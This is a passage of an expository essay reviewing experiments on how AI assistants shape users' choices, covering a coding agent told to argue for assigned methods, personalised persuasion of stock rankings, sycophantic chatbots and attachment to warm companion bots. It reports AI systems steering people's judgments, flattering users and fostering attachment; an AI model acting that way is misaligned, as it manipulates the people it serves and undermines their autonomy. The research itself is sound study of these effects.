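The conversations suggest that other participants went along with the agent's preference. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Many participants probably had no view at that point, so the agent's argument may have been the only one they considered.

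Persuasion also has a drawback when each person hears only one side. Two analysts with the same priorities could choose different methods because the coin flip gave their agents opposite results and each was convinced by a fair argument. Neither would have made a mistake, but the coin would have determined the outcome more than their priorities did. Such analysts would probably agree more often if each heard both arguments.

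A further trial could separate persuasion from deference by having some agents state a preference without giving reasons. The arguments would have made little difference if participants still followed that preference about 86% of the time, but would explain most of the effect if agreement fell close to 50%.

Experiments with false advice show that people can adopt an AI system's answer without a good argument for it. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Far fewer people said they didn't know when they saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. However, these participants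 were answering factual questions, and analysts choosing between two respectable methods had less reason to be suspicious of the AI's suggestion.

The trial probably overstates how hard an ordinary agent would push, because the researchers told the agent to take sides so that they could measure its influence. They also used only one task, with invented data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. They might have resisted more in a field they knew well.

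An ordinary agent also favors particular options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, the coin flips spread the agent's influence evenly between the options. Without them, many analysts using the same model would tend to move in the same direction, which resembles the convergence that Matz and colleagues found in films and Facebook pages. The agent's influence would also be harder to notice, because analysts who compared their work would find that they agreed.

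### Advice that fits the person

Nadia's assistant knows much more about her than the coding agent knew about the analysts. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether such knowledge makes advice more influential. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI system and then rank them again. Each stock came with one argument for investing and one against. Participants' first rankings included all six possible orders, so there was no obvious right answer.

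The researchers assigned the AI system one of the six rankings to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. They then separately varied two kinds of personalisation. In one, the system adapted its speaking style to the participant's personality. In the other, it tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the participant's demographic details and values. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

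Matching the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% (42 of 120) to 59.2% (71 of 120). It also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the system's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

The participants' opinion of the system did not detectably change on any of seven measures, including how correct, trustworthy and likeable they found it and whether they would use it again. The experiment had 240 participants, so it could have missed small changes. But a company that judged its assistant by user ratings could easily miss an effect on decisions as large as this one.

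These participants recognised the personalisation and said they felt more influenced, but they still moved their rankings towards the system's. Those who started furthest from it moved the most, even though they judged its advice to be less correct. Telling Nadia that her assistant tailors its arguments to her might therefore do little to protect her.

It is unclear how far this result extends beyond ranking stocks. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier evidence on personalised persuasion as mixed. In some studies, political messages written for a particular type of voter worked no better than messages for everyone, and larger studies found that a model's training and instructions mattered more than personalisation. Ranking three unnamed companies is also very different from investing one's savings. However, the technology for personalised advice about real savings already exists. In June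 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that lets users connect their financial accounts and saves "financial memories" to personalise its answers.

Personalisation could improve a decision if it draws attention to what the person cares about. If Nadia needs her savings within five years, an assistant that emphasises risk gives her relevant information. In this experiment, however, the system personalised its arguments to support whichever ranking the researchers had assigned. Participants could have better understood how the arguments applied to them and still ended up with a ranking the researchers had chosen.

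### Writing with an opinionated model

Writing assistants can influence opinions less obviously, because the user may never ask for advice. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) summarises an experiment, published by Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted the views they expressed towards the model's.

People who accept an assistant's suggested text may not hold the view it expresses. Suppose Nadia is reviewing a hotel, and her assistant completes her sentence with praise for the mountain air. If she accepts it to save time, the review will contain an opinion she may not hold. She could still come to believe it, as self-perception theory would predict. To find out whether she does, a researcher would have to ask for her opinion later, without the assistant.

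Tao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Draxler and colleagues in which writers who accepted substantial AI contributions to a text reported less ownership of it. By contrast, about half of the analysts in the trial considered the recommendation more their own. This may be because a writer can see which sentences came from the assistant, while an adopted judgment about method leaves no such mark in the finished analysis. If so, people may notice more easily when they have adopted an assistant's wording than when they have adopted its judgment.

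### Asking people to justify their choices

One proposed safeguard is to make people explain why they accept a suggestion. Tao and colleagues tested this with students in a data science course at an American university. The students spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions cited an invented or misapplied theory, another proposed an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted what the results would mean, and the fourth recommended a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

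The main comparison covered 129 students. Some only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down their reasons.

| Suggestions accepted | No justification | Written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

Students who had to give reasons were more reluctant to accept suggestions and also more selective. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions grew from 16 percentage points to 45. But these students still accepted about two in five flawed suggestions, and many of their written reasons were superficial. Some lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaw, and asking them for reasons can't provide that knowledge.

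This safeguard may work less well for the decisions the analysts faced. Stopping to think can help a student discover that a theory doesn't exist. Yield per hectare, however, is a respectable measure, and an analyst who stops to think about it will find several good reasons to use it because the agent has just supplied them. Most of the analysts could justify their choices well, often with the agent's own arguments. A written justification can therefore help catch bad advice without showing whose judgment it represents.

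The timing of the agent's advice might matter more. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option. Their data give some support for asking first. Analysts who had already taken a position kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed. Since a coin flip made the agent equally likely to agree or disagree with them, this implies that they ended up on its side roughly three-quarters of the time, compared with 86% across all decisions. The difference is modest, and analysts who gave their view first may already have been more certain or more knowledgeable.

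KIberblick recommends that users note which way they are leaning before they write a prompt, ask for the best case against the agent's recommendation, and record which alternatives they checked themselves. For example, Nadia could write "beaches, probably" before asking her assistant about holidays. She could later compare her choice with the note, which would also give a researcher some evidence of her tastes before the assistant influenced them.

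### Whether an adopted judgment lasts

The analysts adopted their agent's judgments during a single task, and many regarded the result as their own. This does not show whether they acquired a preference that would last without the agent. A participant who chose yield per hectare might use it in every later analysis or go back to yield per dollar the next day.

Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which personalised dialogues with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction lasted two months. But those dialogues changed beliefs about facts, which people may keep for as long as they remember the evidence. A liking for mountain holidays or a habit of weighting farms equally might not last in the same way.

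The coin flips would make a follow-up fairly easy. Researchers could invite the same analysts back after a month, give them data from a different cooperative and have them work alone. The 92% agreement on the measure of productivity implies that the share originally choosing yield per hectare was about 84 points higher among analysts whose agent had favoured it than among those whose agent had favoured the alternative. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second chose it in the follow-up, 20 of those points would have lasted. Researchers could then show both groups the strongest arguments on each side. If the gap closed, the analysts had been missing information. If it remained, that would be better evidence that the agent had changed what they cared about, such as whether they would rather save farmland or money.

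## Experiments on wanting control and wanting the assistant

The analysts in Anthropic's trial kept the right to decide, although their agent strongly influenced what they decided. Economists have tried to measure how much people value that right for its own sake, which is *v* in the rule for taking decisions back. They have to separate this value from *g*, since people also keep decisions because they expect to do better than whoever would decide for them.

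### What people pay to keep control

Bartling and colleagues compared how people value the same lotteries with and without a decision attached. They first found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it to another person. At that point, keeping the decision and giving it up each amount to a lottery. They then offered the two lotteries with nothing to decide and measured what each was worth to the participant. Suppose Nadia is indifferent between picking an investment herself and letting someone else pick, but values the lottery from her own pick at $10 and the lottery from the other person's pick at $11. The right to pick must be worth about $1 to her, because it makes up the difference.

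In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Participants separately estimated how likely each outcome was. Based on these estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. Overconfidence can't explain this gap, because the estimates already reflect any overconfidence. On net, the wish for control changed about one decision in twelve.

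The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. For example, if Nadia thinks she has a 60% chance of winning $10 by answering a question herself, her bet is worth $6.00. If she keeps betting on herself until her partner's chance reaches 68%, she is turning down a bet worth $6.80 and giving up about 12% of her expected earnings. If the same proportions applied to holidays, her assistant's choices would have to be roughly 9% to 18% better than her own before she let it decide. That is a doubtful assumption, since a quiz takes little time and planning a holiday can take days.

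Betting on your own answer is also closer to relying on your own ability than to choosing between options. This fits the earlier finding from France and Japan that self-reliance explains much of the value of decision rights. An assistant that let Nadia do the interesting part of the planning might therefore satisfy much of her *v*, even if it made the final booking.

Freundt and Herz developed another way to separate the value of choosing from its practical benefits, and found that this value varied substantially among people in a large online sample. Averages don't show this variation. The people who care least about deciding may also be the first to delegate, which was also a problem for Wheeler and colleagues' survey.

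### Accepting advice but refusing action

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested how people's willingness to use an AI system depends on what it would do for them. The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a questionnaire about their values, and the researchers used the answers to build three AI advisors for each person. The first recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite decision. For example, it might advise someone who puts friends ahead of work to skip a friend's party because friendships last longer when people don't overextend themselves.

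After reading three advisors' replies to eight dilemmas, participants considered six new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close, dividing a charity donation and screening job candidates. For each task, they said which advisor they would consult and which they would allow to act for them, and they could refuse all three. They refused all three in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting. The tasks and advisors were the same, so the difference of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.8 to 32.2) comes from whether the advisor would advise or act. Participants refused all three in 27% of the choices about drafting a message they could edit, but those choices involved different situations.

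As in the experiment on negotiations, this reluctance could reflect either a high *v* or ordinary caution. Participants hadn't seen how the advisors would handle the new tasks, and a person who only consults an advisor can still catch its mistakes. The tasks were also hypothetical. Participants still picked an advisor to act for them in 62% of the choices.

An exploratory analysis gives slightly better evidence that something other than caution was involved. The researchers measured how much more strongly each participant held one of two competing values than the other. The third of participants with the strongest leanings refused to consult any advisor 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest. For drafting, the figures were 41% and 16%. People who know what they care about may want to speak for themselves, or they may need less help. The study found no reliable relationship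 between the strength of people's leanings and their refusal to let an advisor act.

Participants also wanted different things from an advisor and from an agent. When choosing whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the advisor that shared their values but argued for the opposite decision (40% of choices). When they moved on to the new tasks, their relative preference shifted by 12.9 points towards the advisor that shared both their values and the decision those values favoured, although no advisor was then a clear favourite. If Nadia replaced her travel advisor with an agent, she might choose one that agreed with her more, and it would no longer challenge her usual tastes in the way she had valued.

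Removing a choice can provoke stronger resistance. Jack Brehm, who devised the free-choice experiment, also proposed that people want a freedom more when it is threatened, which psychologists call reactance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites more recent research showing that restricting people's choices in AI-assisted tasks can make the work feel less autonomous and less meaningful, even if they perform better. Reactance could preserve people's wish to decide if an assistant took over abruptly. It would probably protect Nadia less, because she hands over her decisions herself, one at a time, and can take them back whenever she likes.

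### Five minutes with an AI system or a stranger

People can value control and still come to want an assistant more as they use it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this for emotional support in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Their experiments show how contact with an AI system affects whether people turn to it again, though confiding in an AI system is different from letting it make decisions.

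Participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and had them exchange text messages for five minutes. The AI partner was GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human partners were strangers who had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic.

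Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared both among people who had first wanted AI and among those who had first wanted a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences or choices influence later ones.

The group sizes show how many participants wanted AI before the conversation, and most of the change was in the other group. The results therefore don't clearly show that the AI system won people over.

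| Partner | Participants | Wanted AI before | Wanted AI next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

The before-and-after comparison is rough because the first question was about an experience participants had just described and the second was about a future one. The experiments also had no group that talked to nobody, so we don't know how the answers would have changed without a conversation. Still, the idea that five minutes with a stranger drew people towards humans fits the figures at least as well as the idea that five minutes with AI drew people towards AI.

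The participants' beliefs help to explain why. Before the conversation, they expected a human to be more supportive than AI but also much more judgmental. Talking to a human raised their rating of how non-judgmental the partner was by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale but hardly changed their rating of the partner's emotional support. Talking to AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points and of how non-judgmental it was by 0.52. Both groups learned something about their partner, so much of the shift may be a change in *g* based on new information. If Nadia avoids asking friends for travel advice because she expects them to laugh at her budget, one kind reply might do more to change her habits than switching off her assistant.

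The comparison with strangers also favours AI in some respects. The human listeners wrote about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI systems, and no listener knew the person they were comforting. A friend or a therapist might have done much better.

Whether people had wanted their partner affected their experience only if the partner was AI. Those who chose AI and got it rated their satisfaction 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who chose AI and got a human. Those who talked to a human were about equally satisfied whether or not they had asked for one. Shi and colleagues used another language model to rate the AI systems' messages and found them no more empathetic towards people who had wanted AI, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the messages. It doesn't show that being able to choose improved the conversation, since people who asked for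 AI already thought more highly of AI.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

A preference that people report minutes after a conversation may not last, so Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, which gave them access to the conversations. Participants used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, and sent the first two groups a prompt each day.

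On the first and last days, participants said whom they would want to talk to about personal issues. They could select both a chatbot and a human, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Group | Wanted AI: day 1 | Wanted AI: day 28 | Wanted a human: day 1 | Wanted a human: day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (981 people) | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
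| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The desire for AI in personal matters rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 points in the open-ended group, but fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. The desire for a human fell significantly more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, while the smaller drop in the open-ended group could be due to chance. But at the end, almost three-quarters of the personal group still wanted to be able to talk to a human.

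The non-personal group also used ChatGPT for four weeks, but their preferences did not change in the same way. This suggests that familiarity alone does not make people want the assistant for everything. The change seems to depend on having used it for something like the task in question. On this evidence, an assistant that books Nadia's holidays would not make her more inclined to tell it about her marriage, unless their conversations turned to personal matters.

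Emotional support made up 9.6% of conversations in the open-ended group, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet the two groups' preferences for AI rose by similar amounts. People who use an assistant mainly for other things may need only a few personal conversations to start seeing it as somebody to confide in.

The researchers also analysed more than 300,000 messages to see what predicted the change. Participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to want AI at the end, even after adjusting for what they had wanted at the start. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with almost double the odds of wanting AI (odds ratio 1.98). Unlike the topics, the amount of validation wasn't randomly assigned. People who were warming to ChatGPT may have told it more about their feelings, which gave it more to validate.

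The trial has several weaknesses. The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding most of the others for missing surveys, skipping daily tasks or using the chatbot too little. People who disliked the daily conversations were probably more likely to drop out, so the results describe those willing to keep going. The groups also differed on day 1, when 31.6% of the personal group wanted AI for personal matters, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. That gap is surprisingly wide for random groups and may reflect who stayed in the trial. However, chance differences tend to shrink over time, and this one more than doubled. After adjusting for starting preferences, the odds of wanting AI at the end were still about three times as high in the personal group.

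The researchers asked participants whom they would want to talk to but did not track whom they turned to in daily life. They asked the last question on day 28, while participants were still using ChatGPT, so the trial provides no evidence that the change in preference lasts after people stop using it. The preference could have faded within weeks or continued to grow.

### An assistant that makes other people seem harder work

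In the 28-day trial, people could come to prefer AI because they had discovered its strengths. People could also come to prefer an assistant because it made the alternatives less appealing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic assistants, which readily affirm whatever their users think. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to support the user's views and built a neutral version that presented several perspectives without taking a side.

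In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

A longer trial followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations with an assigned version of the assistant about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep, while a control group had none. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral version.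 The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. Participants also did not spend less time with other people. But the result illustrates another way for *g* to rise. If Nadia rates talking to her sister at 5.7 and talking to her assistant at 5.0, the assistant is 0.7 behind. If her rating of her sister falls to 5.5, the assistant is only 0.5 behind without having improved, and Nadia would see only that the two had become more alike.

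Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that social satisfaction fell because people compared others with the assistant. Participants felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, but the gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to feel understood, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. They also tested whether sycophantic answers made users blame the other person in a conflict, and found no such effect after a single conversation.

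Giving users a choice of assistants may not solve the problem. In another experiment, 500 people talked with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an assistant, then picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This seems to conflict with the finding that people prefer an advisor who argues for the opposite decision, but that advisor still argued from the person's own values. People may welcome disagreement about what to do more than disagreement about what matters. The experiment also included only three exchanges with each assistant, too few to show which one people would prefer after a month.

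### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

People usually want what they like, but they can keep wanting something after they stop liking it, as some smokers do with cigarettes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern among users of AI companions. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

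The researchers used a steering vector to vary the chatbot's friendliness precisely. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. They created five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotion, disclosed things about itself and signalled that it cared about the user. Each participant talked to one version, about either personal matters or British politics.

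At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and partly because they had grown to like the cold ones. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful.

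Attachment grew over the same period. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness rose in every group, slightly faster with the warmer versions, and averaged about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had talked to those versions also scored 5.8 points higher at the end of the month on their intention to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

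Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steadily growing craving. One measure did not rely on self-report. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group that had talked to it only once. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, and people may just have been more polite to a chatbot they had known for a month.

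Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell or did not develop |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less are the worrying group. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would have landed in this group by chance. The actual share is lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence of a real effect. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a cold one, about one more ended up in the worrying group. When the researchers compared warm personal conversations with cold political ones, there was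 about one more for every 11 people.

The month of warm conversations had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health, so wanting the chatbot was a poor guide to whether it was helping them. Liking it was also a poor guide, because people tired of the versions they had liked most at first.

The rule for taking decisions back has no separate term for this kind of wanting. Sadness at stopping fits best under *c*, because it makes resuming harder, although a button that restored Nadia's old settings would not remove it. She could then leave decisions with an assistant because she would miss it, even if she no longer enjoyed it and it was no better at making them than she was.

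This trial also gives some reason to doubt that five minutes with an AI system has a lasting effect. When the group that talked to the chatbot only once answered the same questions a month later, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their intention to seek AI companionship. Changing what people want from AI seems to take repeated use, which a daily assistant would involve.

### Measuring the wish to decide before and after

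None of these experiments measured the wish to decide both before and after weeks of delegation, so they don't show whether delegation lowers *v*. The lottery and quiz experiments measured only once what price people put on control, and the month-long trials measured whom people wanted to talk to, how attached they felt and where they would go for advice. A person who comes to prefer ChatGPT for talking about a bad day may still want to choose her own job as much as before.

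The quiz bets could be adapted to test this. Participants would bet on their own answers or on an AI assistant's, and state how likely they thought each was to be right. For the next three months, a random half would let the assistant choose their meals and trips, while the rest chose for themselves and used it only to look things up. Both groups would then bet again. Suppose the share of expected earnings that people were willing to give up for control fell from 12% to 7% in the delegating group and from 12% to 11% in the other. Delegation would have reduced that share by 4 percentage points. Since the calculation uses each person's own estimate of the assistant's ability, participants who had merely learned to trust it would not count as caring less about control.

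The bets should cover meals and trips as well as quiz questions. In the 28-day trial, preferences changed only among people who were free to talk about personal matters, so people might likewise lose the wish to decide only for the decisions they had handed over. Nadia could stop caring who plans her dinners and still insist on choosing her investments.

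## Populations whose choices were long made for them

The trials described so far lasted from a few minutes to about six months. East Germans lived for 45 years under a communist system with heavy state intervention, which ended abruptly in October 1990. If living with someone else's decisions makes people want more of them, East Germans should show the effect.

### East Germans after reunification

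Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared what East and West Germans wanted from the state in 1997 and 2002. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, with about 7,000 sets of answers from people who had lived in the East before reunification and 11,400 from people who had lived in the West. Many people answered in both years.

The survey asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations: unemployment, illness, family life, old age and needing care. The five possible answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces". The researchers counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for state provision.

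In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to support state provision than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found no sign of the opposite effect, which they had also considered, in which decades under an intrusive state turn people towards free markets. That effect would have resembled reactance on the scale of a country.

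East Germans also had a selfish reason to support state provision. Average income in the East was about 80% of the western level and unemployment was roughly twice as high, so they stood to gain more from it. The researchers tried to remove this motive in two further steps:

1. They estimated how likely each household was to receive state benefits and adjusted for it. The gap between East and West hardly changed.
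2. They adjusted for the money each region received from richer regions and the federal government, because even a well-off person in a poor region benefits from its subsidised schools and employers. This reduced the gap by about a quarter.

The researchers attribute the other three-quarters to the effect of communism on preferences. That would be roughly 12 points of a 16-point gap.

Differences between generations support this reading. The table shows, for each generation, how many percentage points more likely East Germans were than West Germans to support state provision.

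| Situation | Born after 1975 | Born in 1930 or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 11 | 21 |
| Old age | 3 | 49 |

The youngest group had spent only their childhood and early teens under communism. In the West, older people tended to favour state provision less than younger people did, so age alone can't explain why the gap widened. On some questions, support in the East was highest among people born between 1931 and 1945, not among the oldest, who had lived much of their lives before communism.

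Part of the original gap between East and West Germans could have come from emigration. About three million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most eager to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that if emigration were the only cause, the gap would not shrink among the same respondents. It did shrink between 1997 and 2002 among people who answered in both years, which shows that preferences responded to the new system.

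The answers may also reflect what happened after reunification. The first date from seven years later, by which time many East Germans had been unemployed under the new system. Some may have wanted more from the state because they had done badly in the market economy, and adjusting for their current income and job would only partly remove that effect.

Changed beliefs seem to explain little of the gap. East Germans were 11 points more likely to think that social conditions determined their possibilities in life, a belief that gives people a reason to want public support. Adjusting for this belief narrowed the gap only slightly.

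### How long the difference lasted

Between 1997 and 2002, the gap between East and West Germans narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that pace, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007), the published version of the paper, also estimates that full convergence will take one to two generations. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

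The forecast assumed that attitudes would converge at a steady pace, but convergence slowed. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans still favoured state provision more than West Germans did. People who had answered in all three years showed no significant further convergence after 2002, so most of the later narrowing came from younger generations replacing older ones. Even among people born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more likely to support state provision for families and the elderly. They had never lived under communism, so they had probably learned this preference at home.

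This is the closest evidence that people who live under another's decisions come to want them, but it concerns only who should provide financial security. Someone can want the state to guarantee her pension and still insist on choosing her own job, doctor and holidays. Support for state provision is therefore closer to a policy preference than to a low *v*.

Four decades without certain financial choices evidently did not leave East Germans unwilling to make them. Reunification gave them sudden access to financial products they had never been able to use, which *Does Product Familiarity Matter for Participation?* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Haliassos, 2014) treated as a natural experiment on unfamiliar products. According to *Prof. Michael Haliassos in the "Journal of Monetary Economics"*, a notice from IMFS, the institute where Haliassos is a professor, East Germans' use of these products jumped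 to western levels or above, and their use of consumer debt was higher than in the West. However, taking out a loan doesn't prove that someone enjoys financial decisions, and expert support was available.

### Shoppers who carry their brands with them

Tastes for everyday goods can also last. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, used data on which packaged consumer goods Americans bought and where the buyers had lived. A brand that dominates in one part of the country may sell poorly in another, perhaps because people there prefer a different brand, or because of local prices, advertising and what the shops stock.

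Researchers can separate these explanations by studying people who move. Two neighbours who use the same supermarket see the same shelves and prices. If one grew up elsewhere and still buys more of her old region's brands than the other does, her past experience is a likely reason.

Bronnenberg and colleagues found that brand preferences were highly persistent and explained 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. That leaves about 60% for local conditions, which change as soon as a person moves. Suppose a coffee brand has 60% of the market in Nadia's old region and 20% in her new one. If the same split applies to her, she will choose it about 36% of the time right after the move (20 + 0.4 × 40). The 40-point difference shrinks by 24 points at once, and the remaining 16 points fade slowly, if at all.

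These shoppers had no old settings to undo, unlike the users of X who still followed the accounts its algorithm had shown them. Both brands may sit on the same shelf, so *c* is close to zero. The persistence therefore seems to come from the shoppers themselves, or at least from their households, since a shopper may also keep buying a brand because of a spouse or a family recipe.

Some of the persistence may still reflect a belief that the familiar coffee is the safer choice, rather than a taste for it. This explanation is less convincing the longer a person has lived in the new place, because trying another coffee is cheap.

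People also choose where to move. If Nadia picked her new region partly because she already liked its way of life, she might have favoured its brands before she arrived, and the immediate change would look larger than it was. On the other hand, acquired tastes may last longer for groceries than for other choices, because groceries matter so little that people may never reconsider them. A family that reviewed its holidays every year might lose an acquired taste in holidays sooner.

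### Students who could read anything

Brand loyalty and support for state provision both outlasted the conditions that produced them. An experiment with university students in Beijing showed that a lack of interest can be less stable.

China's "Great Firewall" blocks many foreign websites, including major news outlets. People can bypass it with commercial software, but few do. Either they don't want to visit the blocked sites, or they have never had much chance to find out whether they would want to.

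Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with about 1,800 students. Some already used software to bypass the censorship, so the researchers followed them separately without assigning them to a group. This may be why SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports 1,400 randomly assigned students in its summary, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

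The researchers gave a random group of students free access to an uncensored internet for 18 months. They chose a fast, reliable service that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up, so *c* was very small. For the first four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news. In newsletters, they introduced blocked news sites and explained that foreign and domestic outlets often reported the same events differently. Later, the students could earn $2.50 a time by answering quiz questions about articles in the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

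Free access alone made little difference. Nearly half the students never used the service, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. An observer could reasonably have concluded that these students didn't care about uncensored news.

The encouragement showed that this conclusion was wrong for many of them. Even after it ended, students spent on average 435% more time on foreign news sites. The percentage is so large partly because they had read almost no foreign news before. They also came to trust foreign outlets more and were willing to pay more for access. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid a discounted price of $4.50 a month to continue. The published version, *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019), concludes that demand was "not permanently low".

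Chen and Yang conclude that demand was low because the students had underestimated how valuable the information was, a mistaken belief that experience could correct. Fear of the government could also explain the low demand, but they think this unlikely because the students kept reading after the rewards stopped. A few dollars might persuade a nervous student to visit a forbidden site once, but would hardly make the danger seem smaller a year later.

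Another group received the same newsletters and quizzes but no access. These students hardly differed from students who received neither, so being told that foreign news was worth reading had little effect without access to it.

Students with both access and encouragement also knew more about censored events and were more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of its government. Their median moved from the 47th percentile of all students to the 55th on an overall ranking of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and behaviour. In an American Economic Association feature on the study, Yang advises opponents of censorship that "we need to tell people where to look."

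### What an unused option shows

An AI assistant could have a button that lets Nadia plan a holiday herself. If she doesn't press it for years, the assistant's designer may infer that she no longer wants to plan. The Beijing students ignored a free and convenient option, perhaps for similar reasons, but many wanted it after using it for a while. A better test would be to have some users plan their own trips for a few months, then see how many continue without encouragement. Such trial periods might also serve as a test of consent.

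The parallel is imperfect because most of the students had never had regular access to uncensored news, whereas Nadia once planned all her holidays. She knows roughly what she gave up, so she may underestimate its value less than the students did. After ten years, though, she may remember the hours spent comparing hotels better than the pleasure of finding a good one.

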